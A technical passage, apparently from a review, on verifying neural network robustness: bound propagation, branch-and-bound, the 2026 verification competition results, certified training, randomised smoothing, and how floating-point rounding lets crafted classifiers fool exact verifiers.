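β-CROWN brings the condition back in with a multiplier β of at least zero. Since x is not negative in this case, subtracting βx can only lower the value, so x − βx is also a valid lower bound. With β = 1 it is 0 for every x, and the case is closed. (Here α = 0.5 would have done the same on its own.) In a deep case, each split neuron has its own multiplier, and the verifier tunes all the multipliers together with the slopes.

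Without splitting, these bounds can be very loose. *E-Globe* compares α-CROWN's bounds with the exact minimum margins on ten digit images. At an L-infinity radius of 0.01, the bound was on average 0.47 below the exact value. At 0.1 it was 35.5 below, an error about five times the size of the exact value. At the larger radius, α-CROWN took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with 161 seconds for a MIP solver. Bound propagation prevailed because it is fast enough for a verifier to repeat millions of times, even though each bound is no better than a linear program could give.

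### What remains of integer programming

Cutting planes, like splitting, can improve a bound. They are inequalities, such as those Anderson and colleagues add, that remove false solutions of the relaxation. MIP solvers generate them automatically, and GCP-CROWN, an extension of β-CROWN, reuses them. It gives each inequality a multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for a split condition, so the GPU can use the MIP solver's cutting planes.

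BICCOS, a later extension, infers the inequalities from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has closed the case in which neuron 1 is on, neuron 2 is off and neuron 3 is on. No harmful input can have this combination, so every harmful input satisfies

a₁ + (1 − a₂) + a₃ ≤ 2.

If the proof also works without fixing neuron 3, the stronger inequality a₁ + (1 − a₂) ≤ 1 holds, which excludes twice as many combinations. The inequality also applies in every other branch of the search. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) derives rules of this kind from infeasible linear programs and attaches a checkable proof to each, but reports no experiments.

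*Clip-and-Verify* compares all three methods on the same hardware. On a benchmark of 30 queries, β-CROWN proved 20, and adding cutting planes from either the MIP solver or BICCOS raised this to 25. The average time per proved query was 64 seconds with the MIP solver's cutting planes and 32 seconds with those from BICCOS. On a convolutional digit network, β-CROWN certified 71.0% of images, compared with 71.5% using the MIP solver's cutting planes and 76.0% using BICCOS. At most 76.5% could be certified. On the two benchmarks with the largest image classifiers, BICCOS added 1 to 1.5 percentage points, but there are no results for the MIP solver's cutting planes.

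On small networks, the MIP solver in α,β-CROWN takes the bounds l and u from α-CROWN. This makes sense because computing bounds was by far the slowest step in the method of Tjeng and colleagues, and the encoding stays exact.

### Clipping the input region

To save time, verifiers usually compute the hidden neurons' ranges once and reuse them in every case. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing them can take ten seconds per case, according to *Clip-and-Verify*. But each split narrows the set of possible inputs, and the old ranges do not reflect this.

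Clipping uses the split condition to cut away part of the input region. In the two-neuron network at a radius of 0.13, x₁ lies between 0.47 and 0.73 and x₂ between 0.07 and 0.33. When h₂ is on, x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1. Since x₂ is at most 0.33, x₁ must be at least 0.67, and since x₁ is at most 0.73, x₂ must be at least 0.27. The region shrinks to about 5% of its original area, and the range of x₁ − x₂ narrows from 0.14–0.66 to 0.34–0.46. In a deeper network, the linear bounds on a neuron turn its split into a similar condition on the input.

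This version, relaxed clipping, always leaves a box, which can still contain inputs that violate the condition. The new box contains (0.67, 0.27), although its sum is only 0.94. Complete clipping enforces the condition itself when it computes a neuron's range. That would normally require a linear program, but with one condition the problem reduces to finding the best value of a single multiplier, which a GPU can do by sorting. With several conditions, the verifier improves one multiplier at a time. Each round took 0.0028 seconds, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

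The table shows the effect on three benchmarks, which cover the stability of controllers (lsnc), the ACAS Xu networks, and networks used in databases and video streaming (nn4sys). In all three, α,β-CROWN splits input ranges instead of neurons, as is common when a network has few inputs. Each time is the total over the proved queries.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems in millions | Time in seconds |
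|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 | 115 |
| lsnc | relaxed | 66.4 | 98 |
| lsnc | complete | 5.3 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7.2 | 281 |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed | 2.6 | 150 |
| ACAS Xu | complete | 1.5 | 169 |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 | 1,581 |
| nn4sys | relaxed | 2.3 | 1,166 |
| nn4sys | complete | 2.1 | 2,846 |

On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took longer. On nn4sys, the verifier was slower with complete clipping than without clipping. Complete clipping helps most on very hard problems. For a controller of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping. It took 58 hours with relaxed clipping and 22 hours with complete clipping. When the property had to hold over a larger range of states, the verifier finished within three days only with complete clipping, after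 29 hours and about 1.5 billion subproblems.

The gains were smaller on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of certified images from 121 to 131 of 200 on one benchmark and from 138 to 144 of 200 on another.

### Upper bounds without binary variables

A harmful input settles a query on a vulnerable network, but bound propagation cannot supply one. *E-Globe* searches for one using an exact encoding with no binary variables. It writes the input of each unstable ReLU as z = p − q, where p, q ≥ 0 and p·q = 0, and takes p as the output. Since p or q must be zero, p equals max(0, z). The product makes the problem non-linear, and the solver may stop at a local minimum. But every solution corresponds to a real run of the network, so its margin is an upper limit on the smallest margin.

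On 100 small colour photographs at a radius of 0.03, these upper limits were off by 0.003 on average, compared with 0.204 for a standard gradient attack. The paper reports that the attack gave a valid limit for only 42 of the 100 images. This count is too low, because the margin at any permitted input is a valid upper limit, even if the class does not change. The attack took 0.002 seconds, while the other method took up to half a minute.

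A MIP solver was typically a hundred times slower than this upper-bound step on problems with more than about 120 binary variables, and it often hit the time limit of 2,500 seconds. But the MIP solver also has to prove that no smaller margin exists, and the upper-bound step does not. The full search, which uses β-CROWN for the lower bounds, was compared with MIP on one instance, and the speed-up depended on how large a gap the user would accept between the two bounds. The paper classes the method as incomplete. Its pseudocode sets the overall lower bound to the highest bound of any case. This is probably a slip, because it should be the lowest, which in the example at a radius of 0.13 is 0.04, not 0.18.

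### Ising machines

An Ising machine is special-purpose hardware, often optical, that looks for the lowest-energy arrangement of many interacting two-valued units, called spins. This amounts to minimising a quadratic function of binary variables without constraints. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, adapt network verification to such machines. Several of these researchers work for a quantum-computing company in Beijing.

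Constraints must be rewritten as penalties in the quadratic function, and each continuous variable must be encoded as a string of spins. A very small network that classifies iris flowers needed 198 to 338 spins on average, depending on the radius. For the ReLU network, the machine's verdicts matched those of an ordinary MIP solver, but it took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 for the solver.

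For larger networks, Li and colleagues divide the work between the machine and an ordinary computer. The machine generates a candidate on-off pattern for all the neurons, and the computer solves a linear program to check whether any input produces it. If none does, they add an inequality that excludes the pattern. They prove that, given the states of the earlier layers, at most n + 1 neurons in one layer are enough to rule out an impossible pattern, where n is the number of inputs. An inequality for just those neurons also excludes many other patterns.

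On a network with four inputs and 24 ReLUs, this cut the average time per sample, added up over six radii, from 40.8 to 3.0 seconds. The experiment used Gurobi in place of the Ising machine, so the gain comes from the inequalities, not the hardware. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the guaranteed limit is 785 neurons, more than most layers of the networks discussed so far contain. Li and colleagues also halve the number of binary variables for a digit network from 192 to 96, but they compare against an encoding with two per ReLU, and the big-M encoding already needs just one.

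### The 2026 competition

The annual verification competition provides the broadest comparison of these tools. In each instance, a tool gets a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues ran all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and each team could choose a machine with many processor cores or one with a GPU. Speed within the time limit did not affect the score. They rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

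The regular track consisted of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table lists the four best tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that placed ninth of thirteen.

| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
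| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines bound propagation, tuned slopes, MILP solving and a branch-and-bound search on the GPU. nnenum, an older tool from the same university that runs without a GPU, solved 1,378 instances. Most of Vibecheck's methods were already in the literature, but putting them together into a competitive verifier used to take a research group years.

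SuperSimple runs a gradient attack and then α-CROWN, and never splits the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of the difference is because it ran without a GPU and solved nothing on several benchmarks. Still, the figures fit the pattern from earlier experiments, in which attacks found most counterexamples quickly and the search was needed mainly for proofs.

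The same verifier had won the year before. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 16 regular benchmarks, on which α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 and solved 2,575 instances. NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 points and 2,437 instances. The lead over the runner-up shrank from 138 instances in 2025 to 56 in 2026, although the track grew by half. The rise in the winner's total is weak evidence of progress, because the set of benchmarks changed. The share of ranked tools that used a GPU also rose, from four of seven in 2025 to ten of thirteen in 2026.

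### From a fixed radius to a maximum bound

Each competition instance fixes the set of inputs in advance, so the answer is only yes or no. An engineer who wants the largest tolerated perturbation must repeat the query at different radii, for example by bisection, as Carlini and colleagues did with Reluplex. Suppose an attack on the two-neuron network has found a harmful change of 0.16. The query at 0.08 needs no binary variables, because both neurons are stable. At 0.12 the relaxation is enough for a proof, and at 0.14 the verifier has to split once. At 0.15 it finds a tie, which counts as a changed decision. After these four queries, the minimum adversarial distortion is known to be above 0.14 and at most 0.15.

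The later queries are usually the hardest because they test radii closer to the true value. If one of them times out, the largest radius proved so far is still a valid lower bound.

Every query about the maximum resilience Φ_m also needs two copies of the network. Until 2025, the competition's specification format could not express this. The version that Ladner and colleagues introduced in 2026 allows a property to apply the same network more than once and to include linear conditions on the variables. It can express the test of whether Φ_m exceeds a given value, and specialised verifiers are beginning to read the new format.

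## Why exact bounds have not reached large networks

In their review of adversarial examples in automated driving, Yan and Yin name adversarial training and randomised smoothing as promising directions for defence. Adversarial training comes without a proof, and randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee than the exact bound a MIP solver computes. The number of parameters, neurons or inputs in a network does not predict a solver's running time well, so the size of perception networks does not fully explain why exact methods have not been applied to them.

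A network's parameter count can differ greatly from its ReLU count, as in VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its first layer slides 64 small filters over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Together the filters have fewer than 2,000 parameters, but the layer has 3.2 million ReLUs, one for each filter at each position. A later layer has 103 million parameters and only 4,096 ReLUs. In a MIP, the parameters are fixed coefficients. More of them make each linear program slower to solve, but the cases in the search come from unstable ReLUs and from max-pooling units whose largest input is uncertain.

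An exact bound for the same network can be easy or infeasible to compute, depending on which inputs can change and by how much. These determine which ReLUs are unstable. If only one pixel can change, at most 576 of the 3.2 million ReLUs in the first layer are affected, because each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels. If every pixel can change by up to r, the input of every ReLU in that layer can change by up to r times the sum of the absolute weights in its filter.

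### A logical formula written as a network

Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete by translating formulas from the 3-SAT problem into ReLU networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and solving the problem means deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. An algorithm that does this quickly for every formula exists only if P = NP.

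A simple version of the translation has one network input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true. The clause above becomes the neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Fractional inputs could cheat, since all these neurons output 0 when every input is 0.5. Each variable therefore gets an extra term,

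x − max(0, 2x − 1),

which is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The sum of all clause neurons and all extra terms is never negative. It is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

Let this sum be the score of one class, and let the only other class always score 0. The first class scores higher at the input where every variable is 0.5. Changing each variable by up to 0.5 can produce a tie exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. A method that quickly decided every robustness query of this kind would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Verification is also in NP, because a single linear program can check a proposed on-off pattern of the ReLUs.

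The proof concerns the hardest queries, and this network is easy to verify at any smaller radius. For example, if no input can change by more than 0.4, each stays between 0.1 and 0.9. Every extra term is then at least 0.1, and the linear relaxation certifies the network without any splits.

Tools can also solve formulas of moderate size. Ladner and colleagues included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas in the 2026 competition, with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Four tools nevertheless solved all 100 instances, half of which required proving that no assignment satisfies the formula. NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on all networks, unless P = NP, but measurements are more useful for estimating how long a particular trained network will take.

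### Unstable neurons and running time

Tjeng and colleagues counted the unstable ReLUs in each network they verified and the rival classes that the bounds alone ruled out. The solver can ignore those classes because their scores can never be the highest. The table gives averages per image, at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. "Certified" training minimises a provable bound on the error.

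| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Rivals ruled out, of 9 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Digits, fully connected | certified | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 |
| Digits, convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Digits, convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 |
| Digits, larger convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
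| CIFAR-10, residual | certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

The two networks with 4,804 ReLUs have identical architectures, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took 39 times as long. This increase is far below the worst case, in which the 425 additional unstable neurons would multiply the number of cases by about 10¹²⁸.

The number of unstable ReLUs only partly explains running time. Across the eleven combinations of network and radius that Tjeng and colleagues report, its rank correlation with running time is 0.67, compared with 0.25 for the total number of ReLUs. The residual network had the most unstable ReLUs but took only 15 seconds, while the network with 500 ReLUs took more than five minutes. For the smaller network, the bounds could not rule out any of the nine rival classes, so the solver had to consider them all.

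The residual network with more than 100,000 ReLUs, which made exact verification look scalable, misclassified 72.93% of the CIFAR-10 test images without any perturbation. Random guessing among the ten classes would misclassify 90%. Only the remaining 27% of images needed a robustness check. The solver timed out on just 0.31% of the test set, which shows that a general MIP solver can handle a program of this size, but not that it could handle an accurate network of the same size.

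More direct evidence for the effect of unstable neurons comes from ReluSplitter, a tool that makes a network harder to verify without changing its output. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron is stable and returns z. The expression

max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2

also equals z, but both of its neurons are unstable. ReluSplitter makes stable neurons unstable throughout a network in a similar spirit. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances of a benchmark that included such networks, with three times the usual time limit for the modified ones. PyRAT solved 94.

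A developer can also make a network easier to verify by pruning it. In the network with 500 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of second-layer weights to zero, then rescaled the rest. The error on unaltered images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of timeouts from 16.5% to 3.2%. They could then place the adversarial error between 15.03% and 18.26%, a range about a fifth as wide as for the original network. The proofs hold only for the pruned network, so the developer would have to deploy that one.

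### Certified training and its cost in accuracy

Certified training replaces the attack in adversarial training with a bound. The simplest form uses interval arithmetic to pass the range of each pixel through the network. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case, in which the correct class gets its lowest possible score and each rival gets its highest. This training narrows the intervals, which tends to make neurons stable.

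The method also penalises harmless behaviour that interval arithmetic bounds loosely. For x between −1 and 1, the expression max(0, x + 5) − max(0, x + 4) always equals 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 3. Training therefore steers the network away from such combinations, which leaves it fewer ways to fit the data.

In principle, this need not reduce accuracy. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theoretical results that extend the universal approximation property (the ability to approximate any continuous function) to networks that interval arithmetic can verify. However, the construction is likely to be exponential in size, and the networks that people can train in practice lose accuracy.

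The strongest recent figures come from six convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed to the 2026 competition. They were trained with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted average of the loss under attack and the loss from interval arithmetic. This is less restrictive than training on the interval loss alone. α,β-CROWN then checked 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

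| Data and L-infinity radius | Network | Correct without change | Proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

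Good conventional networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points at a radius of 2/255 (two steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255) and by almost forty at 8/255. Still, the methods have improved a great deal since Tjeng and colleagues verified their CIFAR-10 networks, which were correct on 60.86% of images at the smaller radius and proved robust on 49.80%. At the larger radius, the figures were 27.07% and 22.40%.

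Verification time is now a problem for the people who develop these training methods. The 2,994 timeouts in the table alone used 832 hours of computing. They also leave it unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. The standard network leads by almost six percentage points when only proven images are counted, but the wide one would lead by 74.61% to 72.62% if every unsettled image turned out to be robust.

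Certified training also makes a network easy to verify only up to about the radius used in training. When Tjeng and colleagues varied the permitted change for a digit classifier trained at 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rose sharply just above 0.102. Two networks trained in other ways showed no such jump. The largest tolerated perturbation is therefore harder to find for a certified network, because the search has to test radii beyond the one used in training.

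### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

The competition shows that the number of parameters only weakly limits current verifiers. The table lists six benchmarks from the regular track and α,β-CROWN's results on them. "Inputs" is the number of input values that can vary.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
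| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The shares of solved instances are not a fair measure of difficulty, because the last three benchmarks exclude instances that a simple bound could settle. The CIFAR-100 networks were also trained using such bounds. Even so, the smallest networks in the table have the lowest share of solved instances, and all instances for the largest network have been solved.

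Networks with few inputs are much easier to verify. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, but only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input range into small squares. The image generators produce a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The only inputs are that distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. This setup can describe realistic road scenes with few variables, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce.

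VGG-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs and is the largest network in the competition by number of parameters. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it was outside the regular track in 2025. It entered that track in 2026 with 18 instances, which range from changes to a single pixel value to changes to all 150,528, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. Vibecheck proved 16 of the 18, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. Each proof covers one chosen set of changes and does not give the largest change that VGG-16 tolerates on any image. An instance with one variable pixel value is also a far smaller problem than the parameter count suggests.

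The benchmark with the most inputs, 1.2 million, comes from the company Collins Aerospace. All six of its instances ended in a counterexample, which confirms that attacks work at this size but doesn't show whether a proof would work too.

Benchmarks that resemble driving tasks use reduced networks. One includes a version of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network for extracting features. Its input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, whereas a camera frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 6.2 million. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved in 66 of 72 instances that at least one bounding box still identifies the object with enough confidence.

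No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 instances in the traffic sign benchmark. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and no tool settled the other nine. The benchmark's three networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, almost all restricted to −1 and 1 to save memory and energy.

### Why attention resists linear constraints

α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances for the vision transformers at a radius of 1/255, even though these networks are tiny. A transformer divides an image into patches and combines information across them through attention. For each patch, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of one patch by the key of another to get a score for the pair, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values.

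All three lists depend on the input, so the layer multiplies variables by variables, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies variables only by trained constants. No finite set of linear pieces reproduces the product of two variables exactly. If both factors can range from −1 to 1, even the tightest linear relaxation allows their product to take any value from −1 to 1 when both are 0.

Splitting the problem into cases helps less with a product than with a ReLU, which needs only one split. Halving the range of one factor halves the largest error in the product but never removes it. A search can still settle a yes-or-no query if the margin is clearly above or below zero, but it can compute the smallest harmful change only to within a tolerance. The softmax adds to the difficulty because an attention layer's output depends on the actual weights, not only their order.

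The α,β-CROWN team simplified the transformers in the benchmark considerably. The networks have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and one divides a 32-by-32 image into just four patches. The team also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. The networks classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. A transformer that divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16-by-16 patches has 196 patches, so each attention head has to compute 38,416 scores.

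Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances. This would be a large advance over α,β-CROWN, but the benchmark is badly suited to confirming it because its creators removed the images for which an attack succeeded. A faulty tool that returned "proved" every time could also score 200. ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, and the organisers penalised it for ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Exact verification of a transformer is possible in special cases, including a small lane departure transformer covered in the driving experiments below.

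### Methods that scale further and what they give up

Incomplete verifiers are not guaranteed to reach an answer. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, by 2021 they had handled networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. On some benchmarks, they rarely return "unknown". SuperSimple, a basic tool that never splits a problem, solved 149 of 150 instances on a benchmark of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, but it proved none of the instances on the CIFAR-100 networks.

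Randomised smoothing works for a network of any size or architecture, because it uses only the network's outputs. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, runs the network many times and returns the most frequent class. Suppose the most frequent class has a probability of at least p under this noise, and every other class has at most q. Yan and Yin give the theorem that the smoothed classifier then keeps its decision for every change with a Euclidean norm below

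R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, R is about 1.16. More noise increases R directly, but it also makes the images harder to classify, which lowers p.

Unlike an exact bound, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so a vehicle would have to run the network many times for each frame. It also holds only with high probability, because p and q are estimated from random samples. If the network assigns the same class to all 10,000 noisy copies, p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies raise R only to about 3.8σ.

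R may also be much smaller than the smallest change that makes the network fail. Another theorem in the review shows that p and q alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since some network with the same probabilities would fail just beyond R.

The size of the guaranteed radius also depends on the norm. The L1 norm of a change is never smaller than its Euclidean norm, so a Euclidean radius of 1.16 also covers every change whose L1 norm is below 1.16. For the L-infinity norm, the radius has to be divided by the square root of the number of inputs. VGG-16 has 150,528 inputs, so the radius becomes 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one step of brightness.

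Conformal methods give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a bound on the worst case. Two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and its successor n2v, use them for large networks. The basic method draws random changes from the permitted set and records the margin of the correct class for each. If the smallest margin among 999 draws is 0.2, the chance that one further draw falls below 0.2 is at most 1 in 1,000, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure. This holds for any network, however large, provided that the further draw comes from the same distribution.

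Random sampling can miss failures that an attacker, who chooses changes deliberately, could find. Suppose a digit classifier fails only when each of 20 particular pixels is in the top tenth of its permitted range. A uniform random change has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of meeting this condition, so sampling would in practice never reveal the failure. A gradient attack might find it within seconds, and an exact method would find it given enough time. A failure that rare may be acceptable under ordinary sensor noise, but the engineer then has to show that noise on the road follows the distribution used for sampling, which requires evidence about the sensor rather than the network.

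## Rounding errors and the trustworthiness of a computed bound

Unlike sampling, an exact verifier is meant to prove that no harmful change exists, but its proof applies to a network that computes with real numbers. A vehicle's processor uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and it rounds after every operation. The solver also rounds, and it accepts solutions that slightly violate its constraints. A bound can therefore be wrong even if the encoding is correct.

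The order of operations also affects the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. Evaluating it from left to right in the usual 64-bit format, which holds about 16 decimal digits, gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 2020. A neuron may add thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two computers.

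### A binary variable that is not quite binary

A MIP solver accepts a value for an integer variable if it lies within a small tolerance of a whole number. Suppose the tolerance is 0.00001 and the big-M encoding uses M = 10,000, the baseline value used by Cheng and colleagues. A ReLU with input z = −0.2 should have binary variable a = 0 and output y = 0. The solver may instead accept a = 0.00001, and the constraint y ≤ M·a then allows any output up to 0.1. The other upper bound, y ≤ z + M(1 − a), only limits y to 9,999.7, so it has no effect.

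This is enough to reverse the answer in the two-neuron network from the earlier sections. The margin is h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.1, and at a radius of 0.1 the worst input is (0.5, 0.3), where h₁ = 0.2, h₂ = 0 (its input is −0.2) and the margin is 0.1. If the solver sets h₂ to 0.1, the margin becomes −0.1, and the solver reports this input as harmful although the network classifies it correctly. With the bounds l = −1 and u = 1, the false value of h₂ could be at most 0.00001, and the margin would stay above 0.0999. Tjeng and colleagues say their tight bounds also made the problem numerically better behaved.

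Running the network on the reported input exposes the false alarm. The verifier still can't report the network as safe, because the solver may have stopped searching when it found the false solution. The verifier has to tighten the bounds or the tolerance and continue the search.

Tolerances of this kind only add solutions, so they can make the smallest harmful change look smaller than it is. Rounding inside the solver can also remove true solutions, which is more dangerous because it produces a false proof and leaves no input to test.

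### Certified networks that failed

Zombori and colleagues designed a network to provoke a false proof of robustness from MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. For some inputs, one of its neurons computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The network adds the 1 last and gets the correct value, 1. If the solver adds it earlier, rounding gives 0, and one of the two classes disappears from the model. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of weights with each of three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. The solver missed the existing harmful inputs in every case.

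Weights of that size are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues spread each one over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, a typical weight is only between 2 and 3. The attack still worked against all three solvers in more than 90% of cases at ω = 2⁵⁴, and in every case at larger values of ω. Such a network acts as a backdoor when attached to an ordinary digit classifier. A top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 triggers whatever behaviour the designer chose, and the verifier does not detect it. Making very small changes to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that other attacks are possible.

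This attack needs a dishonest supplier, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that trained networks with unaltered weights can fail too. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then used the verifier to find the permitted input with the smallest margin. They changed that input's pixels at random, by less than a millionth at a time, until the running network misclassified it.

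They tried this on 32 digit images and 32 colour photographs, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions on ordinary processors and GPUs. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least one for each implementation on each data set. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so their result is not an error rate for ordinary certificates. For an honestly trained network, rounding probably moves the true bound by much less than any realistic sensor error. An engineer might therefore verify a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that this guarantees nothing, since some networks magnify numerical errors, and MIPVerify had returned invalid numbers for certain pruned networks. They are right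 that an arbitrary safety margin is not a proof. To prove the smaller radius, the engineer would have to bound the rounding error on the actual chip and show that the certified margin in score is larger.

Looser methods leave more room for rounding error. CROWN, the basic bound propagation method, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones at the edge. But Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN gave a false certificate, and they found harmful inputs for all five implementations. They exploited a common shortcut: the verifier merges layers whose ReLUs are always on, so it computes with different weights from those the network uses when it runs.

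### Tests with known answers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors, which are hard to detect. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may still be wrong, because counterexamples can be hard to find. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and the organisers later found these results unsound. In 2026, ACT was the only tool to report proofs for all 200 instances of the same benchmark.

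In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain counterexamples known only to the designers. For each chosen input, they planted a harmful change close to a corner of the permitted set. They trained the network to misclassify the changed input by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. The training reused attacks from the last 300 rounds so that the network stayed resistant to earlier ones. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. In two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

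α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported up to ten false proofs, all on networks with average pooling, which replaces each small patch of values by its mean. Both tools use the same library for computing bounds, auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that neighbouring patches never overlap or leave gaps, and silently returned wrong bounds when they did. Its developers have since corrected this. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs on networks with attention or the tanh activation function. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the cause remains unknown. No tool reported a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling.

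The pooling error shows that agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence, because they may share the same faulty code. Zhou and colleagues could detect the error only because they already knew the correct answer.

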